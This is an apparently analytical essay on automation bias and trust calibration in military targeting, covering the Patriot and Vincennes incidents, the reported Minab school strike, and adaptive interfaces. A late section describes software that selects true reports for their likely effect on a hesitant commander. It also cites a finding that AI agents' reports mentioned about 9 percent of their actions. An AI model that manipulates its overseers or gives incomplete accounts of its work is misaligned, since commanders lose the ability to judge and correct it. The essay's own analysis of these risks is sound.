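Suppose a commander starts with a and b at 2, so that trust in a targeting system is 0.50. A staff officer whose trust in the system is 0.90 gives a briefing. The commander's trust in the officer is 0.80, and the weight is 5. The briefing adds 5 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 1.6 to a, which raises the commander's trust in the system to 3.6 / 5.6, or 0.64. A second briefing from the same officer would raise it to about 0.70, even if the officer had learned nothing new. A commander who hears the same endorsement every morning could come to trust a system without further evidence that it works.

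The model matched people's ratings better than a version that left out what partners said, with typical errors of 0.057 instead of 0.085 for the accurate drone and 0.082 instead of 0.107 for the other. This is only modest support, because the fuller model has two extra values to adjust and Guo and colleagues tested both versions on the same ratings they used to fit them. The participants were also equals with a shared bonus, and the model depends on their having reported their trust honestly. A captain who knows that the general championed a system may not report trust in it honestly.

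Staff review also changes what the commander sees. If the officer in the table passes on only the 182 accepted recommendations, 170 of them are right, so the software seems to the commander to be right 93 percent of the time instead of 90. A trained reviewer has already missed the 12 remaining errors, so the commander is less likely to catch them than errors nobody has screened.

A briefing can also hide how uncertain a recommendation is. "The software rates this convoy as probably hostile, based on one five-hour-old image" easily becomes "a hostile convoy" on a slide. If the intelligence and operations staffs both took the claim from the same software, the commander may think that two teams reached it independently. Staff should state which claims came from the software, the confidence it assigned to each, and what they checked without using its output. They should also report the recommendations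 they rejected, so that the commander learns how often the software is wrong.

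## Over-reliance on recommendations in military operations

An officer who relies too much on a targeting system can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a building that the software has mislabelled. An error of omission is missing something because the system didn't flag it, such as an ambulance parked outside. Automation bias, or favouring a system's output over other evidence, can cause both.

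### How pressure affects each error

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight with or without an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed more of the events it did not flag than those without it. They also followed its wrong prompts when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them.

Time pressure encourages errors of commission because accepting a recommendation is faster than checking it. Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows that an officer has skipped a search. A recommendation stays on the screen until someone deals with it, so the search is the easiest work to drop. In the Army drone experiment described earlier, people missed most map changes that coincided with a flashing request, but that result concerns attention in general. No one appears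 to have measured how workload affects omissions by command staff who use a targeting aid.

A reliable system can make over-reliance worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### An experiment in nine countries

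Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten further rounds, they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and chose "friendly" or "enemy". In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer.

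The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

When the advice came from AI, the rate of switching was about 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure, because those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Taking advice is also reasonable when the picture doesn't contain the answer.

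Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers when an AI disagreed or agreed with them. After adjustment for other differences, they switched 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If staff follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could increase their reliance before longer training reduced it. But the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone, and the switching rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

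### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the civilians.

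The difference between cadets and civilians may not come from military training. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so they had less reason to stick to their own answers. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores. However, the civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI errors widely familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

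Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make under-reliance much more common than over-reliance. That figure is probably too high. It covers 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (2,360 × ½ × 0.44 ≈ 519), so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

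Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, even though its advice was no more likely to be right under that label. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of calibrated trust, but the cadets were relying on a description that was unrelated to accuracy. An officer who relies on a "fully tested" label needs it to be true for the conditions in which the officer is operating.

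The cadets were not yet officers, and they identified single aircraft without radios, colleagues or competing tasks. The design also couldn't detect omissions. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers, but no one appears to have published one yet.

### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that normally favoured the automatic settings.

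In the first accident, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile heading for the battery's radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the classification rule was very broad because it covered such missiles from all over the world. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms.

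Ten days later, a Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a different mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but the crew reported that it was descending and sending a military code. Navy investigators attributed the misreading to stress and the expectation of an attack, so the crew probably believed that they were following the data. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this. That overstates what Aegis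 did, because the crew had to decide what the aircraft was.

| | Patriot | Vincennes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's data | Wrong: reported missiles that were not there | Largely right: a climbing aircraft with a civilian code |
| Crew's error | Relied on the false reports | Misread the data to fit an expected attack |
| Display | A threat symbol concealed how broad the rule was | Altitude appeared as a number, so the crew had to work out the trend |
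| Lesson for training | Practise spotting false alarms | Practise looking for evidence against an expected attack |
| Default mode | In the second accident, automatic fire once the launchers were ready | A person had to authorise firing, and did |

Teaching crews to be more sceptical of automation might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped a crew that misread accurate data. A better display might have helped in both cases. If an aircraft's path, speed and change in altitude appear beside its label, an officer can see when the label doesn't match them.

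The default mode matters because people under pressure may forget which mode the system is in. An order to make a weapon ready should never also be an order to fire. But on the Vincennes, a person controlled firing and approved the shot based on the crew's false reports.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during morning lessons. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Intercept (2026) reports that most of the dead were children.

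The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still listed it as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly produced the coordinates without checking them against current images or intelligence. Recent satellite images showed clear signs of a school, and the school had long been online. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that even a search of Iranian business listings found it.

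The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which credits the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

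An interface can show that a record is old, but not a note it has no access to, so the officer at the screen did not know about the analyst's warning. In July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns and what review follows.

The pace of the campaign left less time to find the error. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The military also had fewer people to look for civilians. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Central Command's civilian-casualty team went from ten people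 to one, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times.

### What is established and what is reported

As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but an official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and needed further study. Most accounts of the cause therefore rely on unnamed officials.

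| Claim | Standing | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The building was a working school | Established | Satellite images and online records |
| US forces hit it | Very likely, but not formally acknowledged | Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that it "correlated" with a US attack |
| The target record was out of date | Reported by several outlets | Unnamed people familiar with the preliminary inquiry |
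| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Reported | Press accounts of the unreleased investigation |
| Maven recommended the site | Reported | Bloomberg |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Reported | Officials involved in the unreleased review, speaking to Bloomberg |
| Someone checked the intelligence just before the strike | Unknown | No public account |

Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were at fault for the missile strike. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people and reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. These early accounts were not official findings. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reported that the President first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible.

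In September, Bloomberg reported that the review had found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan (2026) relays this report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the findings, since AI was one of four causes and the Pentagon had announced nothing.

The early and later accounts can both be true. People failed to correct the record, and reliance on software may explain why nobody caught the error before the strike. Semafor reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while a base like the one at Minab would already have been on a list. Maven could still have recommended a site from that list, and officers could have taken the recommendation as evidence that the entry was accurate. That would be an error of commission,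 made worse by an omission if they assumed the system would have flagged a school. No public account describes what the officers saw or how long they looked, so this is a guess.

There are also fewer independent sources than there appear to be. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times but says the Defense Intelligence Agency was replying to Bloomberg, so the newspaper probably carried a Bloomberg story. A July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) takes its account of the 2019 note from press reports. The note is plausible and specific, but repetition doesn't confirm it.

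### What changed in Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

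These changes address the right weakness. A comparison with public maps or listings might well have flagged the Minab school, even without the 2019 note. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, so the next planner will encounter the same error unless a person updates the record after a flag.

Flags can also lead officers to miss wrong targets, because officers may assume that a target without a flag is sound. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong, and that the software flags 8 of them, misses the other 2, and also flags 5 percent of the sound targets.

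- Correct flags: 8
- False flags: 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50
- Wrong targets without a flag: 2 of 942

At 45 seconds each, reviewing all 1,000 targets would take 12.5 hours. Staff who spent the same time on only the 58 flagged targets would have about 13 minutes for each and would probably catch most of the eight errors among them. The other two errors, which are among the unflagged targets, would get no review. Staff therefore need to keep some time for unflagged targets, starting with those near homes, schools and hospitals.

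### A false report about a Chinese ship

Over-reliance can begin well before a recommendation reaches a commander. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated in spring 2026 said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board. They called off the operation after officials determined that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to AFP's summary in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

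In a newsletter account of the CNN story, *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, Brittiney V (2026) adds that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts, and that the analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. If so, the formatting may have done as much harm as the initial analysis, because officers expect a report in that format to have passed human checks, and the layout would have made a chatbot's guess look reliable.

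In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out uncertainty, but that AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong.

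The ship case also provides some evidence in favour of human review, because people did find the mistake, although aircraft were reportedly already in the air by then. Intercepting a ship takes long enough for someone to ask where a claim came from, but there is much less time to do this for each target on a list of 1,000 in a day.

### How much time each approval gets

An officer who approves or rejects 30 recommendations an hour has 120 seconds for each. At 80 an hour, the officer has 45 seconds. These rates are illustrative, as no public figures show how many recommendations each officer reviewed in the Iran war. The first day's 1,000 strikes averaged about 42 an hour across the whole force.

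A proper check means opening the latest image, comparing it with the target record, looking for signs of civilians and searching for other analysts' notes. If each check takes five minutes, one officer can do 12 an hour.

| Recommendations an hour | Time for each | Share one officer could check properly | Officers needed to check all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 5 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 40% | 3 |
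| 42 | 86 seconds | 29% | 4 |
| 80 | 45 seconds | 15% | 7 |

If a lone officer has to review 80 recommendations an hour, checking 12 of them properly would leave no time even to read the other 68. Dividing the time equally would mean checking none of them properly. Approval at that rate can still catch an obvious mistake, such as a target in the wrong country, but it is a poor safeguard against a plausible one, such as a school listed as a naval building in every military record.

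The last column is more encouraging. Seven reviewers would cost little compared with a campaign, so the shortage of time is partly the result of staffing decisions. A real team would have to be larger than seven, because reviewers need breaks and recommendations tend to arrive in bursts.

Reviewers can usefully check a recommendation only against a source it was not based on, so extra time alone does not help. An officer with two hours and the same outdated record would still have approved the Minab strike.

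### The military's reply

Military leaders say that commanders remain in control. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper said AI lets leaders analyse large volumes of data in seconds, but that "the final decision is always made by a human". Pentagon officials add that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision at Minab.

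This establishes who is responsible, but not whether that person is likely to notice an error. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

The military has a better argument about pace. Planners usually choose fixed targets long before a war, so 1,000 strikes in a day don't mean that officers considered 1,000 targets that day. The Minab record had been wrong for about a decade, long enough to correct it. The evidence fits years of neglected records as well as it fits Defense One's explanation that Maven moves faster than people can validate its targets. Speed matters most in the last check before a strike, when staff have to confirm that hundreds of old entries are still correct.

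AI can help with that check, as the military says. Software can compare every target with recent images and public listings much faster than people can, and fatigue doesn't affect it. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Commanders who use AI to generate targets faster should therefore also use it to check them at the same rate, and give people enough time to investigate what it finds.

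An adaptive interface could protect the time reviewers have for each recommendation. When they fall behind, it could send new recommendations about fixed targets more slowly instead of showing less information about each one. A decision about a building can usually wait an hour, but urgent targets, such as a missile launcher about to fire, would need a separate queue with its own reviewers.

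## Interfaces that respond to the operator's trust

Officers given more time may not spend it checking the right recommendations. Some researchers therefore propose interfaces that respond to trust as well as workload. The software would estimate whether an officer trusts the system too much or too little in the present case. It might respond to too much trust by showing a warning or a reason for doubt, or by requiring a check before approval, and to too little by showing more supporting evidence.

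### What happens when an estimate is wrong

The software needs to estimate both the officer's trust and the system's reliability in the current case. Suppose a system is labeling vehicles seen through cloud cover, where only 55 percent of its labels are right, and an officer treats them as if 90 percent were. In the first row of the table, the software gets both estimates right, and in each of the other rows it gets one wrong. All the numbers are invented.

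| Error | Trust: actual / estimated | Reliability: actual / estimated | What the interface does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% / 90% | 55% / 55% | Requires a check that the officer needs |
| Reliability too high, because it comes from clear weather | 90% / 90% | 55% / 90% | Nothing, so the officer keeps accepting wrong labels |
| Reliability too low | 90% / 90% | 90% / 55% | Requires checks on labels that are mostly right |
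| Trust too low, because the officer rejected two labels for unrelated reasons | 90% / 40% | 55% / 55% | Adds supporting evidence and makes the over-reliance worse |
| Trust too high, because the officer agreed only after checking | 55% / 90% | 55% / 55% | Requires a check that the officer has already made |

Overestimating reliability is especially dangerous because it removes the warning for every officer at once. The reliability estimate is also more useful than the trust estimate, because a system that could detect when its labels were unreliable could display that directly, with less need to estimate anyone's trust.

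Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compared people's trust in it with its estimated reliability as they worked. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Its starting reliability estimate, 0.925, came from the language model's score on a general knowledge test. Participants' starting trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 0.658. The chatbot therefore found under-trust at the start of every session, before anyone had asked a question. Its standard message for under-trust told people that they could rely on it, although nobody had measured how well it did these tasks.

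The standard warnings had little effect. When a warning about over-trust appeared alone, the person's estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. Ding and colleagues also note that a gap between the estimates of the person's trust and the chatbot's reliability doesn't show which estimate is wrong. A hidden researcher judged the chatbot's reliability during the sessions, so the study tested the design more than the software's ability to run on its own.

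### A decision model for trust and workload

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), from Purdue University, describes the most detailed attempt to control trust. In a simulated reconnaissance task, people searched 15 buildings per mission, about half of them with gunmen inside. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70 percent of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds.

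The robot's reports had three levels of transparency. The low level gave only the robot's finding and recommendation. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger the sensors had detected, and the high level also included seven thermal images that people could judge for themselves.

The software chose the level with a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the important states are hidden. It had four parts:

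- **Hidden states:** trust is low or high, and workload is low or high.
- **Observations:** the person agrees or disagrees with the robot, and takes a certain time to answer.
- **Inputs:** the current recommendation, whether the last one was right, and the level of transparency. The software controls only the transparency.
- **Reward:** a score that penalises time lost through the choice of armour and time spent deciding.

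Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people recruited online. It estimated that 87 percent started with high trust. In the model, people with high trust agree with the robot 98 percent of the time, and people with low trust disagree more than 99 percent of the time. A single disagreement therefore changes the estimate sharply. Ignoring any change in trust since the start, the probability that a person who disagrees has high trust is:

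(0.871 × 0.0213) ÷ (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13

"Trust" in this model means little more than agreement with the robot. Someone who spots a gunman in a thermal image and overrules the robot looks distrustful, even if their general opinion of it hasn't changed. The model also treats a slow answer as a sign of high workload, although the person may be studying the images carefully.

The reward combines the two penalties with a weight, ζ, between 0 and 1:

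reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Agreement with the robot was a poor goal because following its advice could take longer than ignoring it. When the robot recommended light armour, following the advice took an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, while heavy armour always took 7. People with no other evidence should have ignored that advice unless the robot was right more than 80 percent of the time. Someone who could read the thermal images perfectly would have averaged 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 seconds, plus the time spent looking at them.

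The researchers calculated a policy for each of three values of the weight ζ. With ζ at 0.50, the software never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to read. It added the danger bar when the robot recommended light armour and the person probably had high trust and high workload. When the robot recommended heavy armour, a mistake wasted only 4 seconds, so the software chose displays to keep trust high. If the last recommendation had been right and workload was probably low, it showed a trusting person only the basic report. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, the software showed the images when trust was very probably high, to make people look before agreeing.

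Two further online experiments, with 100 and 97 people, tested these policies. Always showing the images produced the best decisions but took the longest. The adaptive policies fell between the fixed low and fixed high displays on both accuracy and speed, so they did not beat the best fixed display on either measure. With ζ at 0.91, people made better but slower decisions than with the fixed medium display, a trade-off that designers could adjust.

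Switching at random between full and basic reports would probably also have produced results between the two extremes. The experiments didn't include that comparison, so they can't show how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed. The model also came from missions in which the display never changed, so it could not account for the effect of changing it. Nobody has reported testing these policies on commanders.

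### Detecting over-reliance from choices

A simpler method looks only at whether people choose the option more likely to succeed, the automation or doing the work by hand. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) compare the automation's probability of success with the person's. The software classifies it as over-trust when people use the automation even though they are more likely to succeed by hand, and as under-trust when they work by hand even though the automation is more likely to succeed.

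They tested the over-trust rule in an online drone simulation in which people looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather but only 50 percent in a storm, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. In some groups, people who repeatedly relied on it during the storm saw or heard a cue just after choosing it again. Of the 194 participants, 116 got far enough to be included in the analysis.

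| Cue | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Written message that the choice might be a bad idea | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |

The written message worked best, perhaps because it referred directly to the choice. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they are about the size expected from the share of inspections done manually. People who inspected manually in the storm were right 86 percent of the time. If 22 percent of inspections were manual and the rest were right 50 percent of the time, overall accuracy should be about 58 percent (0.22 × 86 + 0.78 × 50). If 63 percent were manual, it should be about 73 percent. The written message did significantly improve a separate measure of how well people distinguished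 potholes from clear road.

This is encouraging, because the people without cues barely changed their behaviour despite the storm and the indicator. But the experiment didn't include a group that got the written message as soon as the weather turned, regardless of what they had chosen. A clear, well-timed message might have worked just as well without detecting over-trust. The experiment also ended before the weather improved, so it didn't test whether people would return to the automation when it became reliable again.

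Okamura and Yamada controlled the drone's reliability and could assume that people would outperform it in the storm. A command post would have to estimate the software's reliability and the officer's skill for each task. If it used an average officer's skill at recognising vehicles, it might prompt an expert to rely on software less accurate than they are, or a novice to overrule software that is more accurate.

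### Choosing what kind of evidence to show

Neither low trust nor high trust always calls for more information. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical method that requires a display to show more when trust is low. In the paper's example, a person has to keep a robot above a minimum speed. Showing the speed is enough at high trust, but at the lowest trust the smallest acceptable display shows the robot's position and the direction of its camera, even though the camera is unrelated to its speed. The accuracy-focused Purdue policies, by contrast, showed the most when trust was high.

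These rules conflict because both concern only the amount of information. An officer who trusts a system too little needs good reasons to accept its advice, while one who trusts it too much needs reasons to doubt it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this distinction with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. Each person answered 30 questions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

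The doctors accepted 26 percent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

The researchers then added an explanation supporting the advice when trust was 4 or lower, and when trust was above 8 they added reasons the advice might be wrong. These changes reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 percent. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also notes that explanations have sometimes increased over-reliance.

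A forced pause of ten seconds also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. This is the best evidence that adapting to trust can improve decisions, but the method depended on people rating their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict high and low trust accurately enough from the interactions alone. A commander can't stop to give a rating after every recommendation, and often won't learn the right answer for days.

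### Pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

Military researchers have proposed using a live estimate of trust in the same way. Scielzo and Kocak (2021), in *A Multi-Domain Robotic Teammate Framework*, suggest training software to infer trust from body-sensor data. That estimate would determine how much information a shared display presents and how often.

In a later study, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 military pilots and 14 novices direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences from an F-16 simulator. A tablet combined the uncrewed aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. A score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each aircraft's readings to check the score.

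Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet, which prompted them after 45 seconds without a rating. Average trust was 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good or started well, and 2.37 where they were bad or started badly. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust for the rest of the mission. That would be a serious problem if a good system became unreliable halfway through.

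The result may reflect how many recommendations were right or wrong rather than their order. The paper describes the mixed missions as having three recommendations of one kind followed by two of the other, so the early recommendations were also the majority. Its table of missions gives a different order for two of the four, which makes the finding more uncertain. A better test would use equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations and vary only which came first.

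The study measured trust without changing the display in response. The experimenters lost much of the wristband data, partly through their own mistakes and partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal, as a real cockpit or an armoured command vehicle would. Heart rate changed slightly around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right, but surprise or disappointment could explain that as well as trust could.

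### Adapting to workload, awareness and trust together

Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, propose adapting interfaces for drone swarm operators to trust, workload and situation awareness together. Trust can be too low, calibrated or too high, and workload can be too low, balanced or too high. Situation awareness has four levels, from none to predicting what will happen next. This gives 36 possible combinations.

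Designers would have to learn which change works in each combination, and some combinations may be too rare to study. Combinations are also harder to judge correctly than single states. If software judged each state correctly 80 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51 percent of the time (0.8³).

The number of possible displays grows even faster. If the software can show or hide each of 20 items, there are 2²⁰ possible displays, more than a million. Vinod and colleagues use mathematical shortcuts to search such sets, but these can't make up for not knowing how officers will react. A display change that improves one state can worsen another.

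| Change | State it may improve | State it may harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take over a task | Workload | Awareness, because the officer stops following the task |
| Add detail about a threat | Awareness | Workload, because there is more to read |
| Show the system's past errors | Trust, if it is too high | Workload, because the officer checks more |
| Select the recommended answer in advance | Workload | Trust, because accepting without checking becomes easier |

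Kohn and colleagues deal with these conflicts by having the interface balance workload first, then improve awareness, then calibrate trust. An overloaded person can't absorb the extra information the later steps require. In their example, an operator has too much to do and doesn't trust software that identifies targets. The interface first suggests or preselects the target's identity and delays battery alerts. It then adds detail and alternative identifications, and finally shows the software's confidence and known weaknesses.

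That order is sensible for an operator who distrusts good software, but it could be dangerous for one who is overloaded and trusts bad software, because the interface would preselect an answer before giving any reason to doubt it. When a recommendation concerns a strike, the first step should only remove other work, such as the battery alerts. Kohn and colleagues say their approach still needs validation, so the order is a reasonable starting point but not an established rule.

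### Can an interface manage trust without manipulating the commander?

Suppose a commander hesitates over a strike, and the software rates the commander's trust as too low. It displays three reports that support the strike and leaves a patrol's conflicting report one click away. The commander approves the strike. Every report on the screen was true, but the software selected them for their likely effect on the commander, who remains responsible for the result.

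The Purdue experiments had a mild version of this problem. One policy sometimes gave people less information to keep their trust high, but only four seconds in a game were at stake. A commander would reasonably object to the same method in a targeting system, even if it improved average results.

One answer is to show only true evidence. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a common standard, under which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried showing a message that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning. The standard would rule out this message, which didn't help anyway.

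But true evidence can still mislead by leaving things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that AI agents' reports on their own work mentioned only about 9 percent of their actions. A better rule is that the interface may add evidence in response to the operator's trust but never remove essential evidence. For the ammunition convoy described earlier, the report of shelling near the bridge would stay on the screen no matter how little the officer trusted the software.

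The interface can also show the operator that it has adjusted something. Ding and colleagues showed participants the estimates of their trust and of the chatbot's trustworthiness, but acknowledge that these displays may have influenced the participants' ratings. For a busy officer, a note such as "Extra check added: you accepted the last 40 labels" would be more useful than a trust score, because it describes something the officer did and can explain if the software's inference is wrong. A bad adjustment can still do harm when it is disclosed, and an officer under pressure may not read the note.

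Designers should also aim for correct decisions rather than acceptance of the software's recommendations. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues against efforts that only try to increase trust, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats appropriate reliance as the goal. Aiming for correct decisions keeps the software from counting every approval as a success, but it isn't enough alone. The Purdue reward already scored decisions and time, and the resulting policy still withheld detail. A manufacturer might also be tempted to score acceptance instead of correctness when the correct answers come too late. The armed forces should therefore choose the goal and its weights themselves, and check how often officers accept recommendations known to be wrong.

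Letting the operator switch off the adjustments protects the commander's authority most directly, but an officer who trusts the system too much will see the least reason to keep the warnings. The switch should therefore control only optional help, such as extra explanations and cues. Checks before a strike should apply to every officer, so that neither an overconfident officer nor software that misjudges an officer's trust can remove them.

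## Testing whether an interface deserves trust

Testers have to measure how well an interface works before they can judge whether a commander trusts it too much. They have to check several properties separately, because one overall score would obscure individual failures. For example, an interface can display accurate confidence estimates but still hide a warning whenever the commander is busy.

### Six properties and their measures

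The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a US civil aviation design standard, gives a useful starting list of requirements to test. An automated system should show its user what mode it is in and what it will do next, report any failure, avoid interfering with manual work and allow a manual override. An adaptive command interface also has to assess its operator's state correctly, keep vital information on the screen and show uncertainty accurately.

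| Property | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Judges the operator's state well enough | Share of overloaded minutes it detects and share of its alarms that are right, with new people and new tasks |
| Changes predictably | Share of its next changes that trained operators can predict |
| Keeps critical information visible | Number of possible displays in which an item on an agreed list is missing or covered |
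| Can be overruled | Time a busy operator needs to undo a change, and whether it stays undone |
| Reports uncertainty honestly | Gap between stated and actual accuracy in each condition, and the Brier score |
| Fails to a known display | Share of deliberate faults after which the standard layout returns in time, with no message lost |

A correlation with workload isn't enough to pass the first test. In a 13-person experiment by Miller and colleagues, heart measurements and response times together explained 55 percent of the variation in workload ratings. These signals therefore contain information about workload, but the result doesn't show how often software using them would miss an overloaded officer or raise a false alarm. The software should also have to outperform a simple count of open tasks.

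To test predictability, an instructor can pause an exercise and ask the officer what the interface will do if five more aircraft appear. An officer who often guesses wrong will be surprised by the interface in battle, even if each change it makes is sensible.

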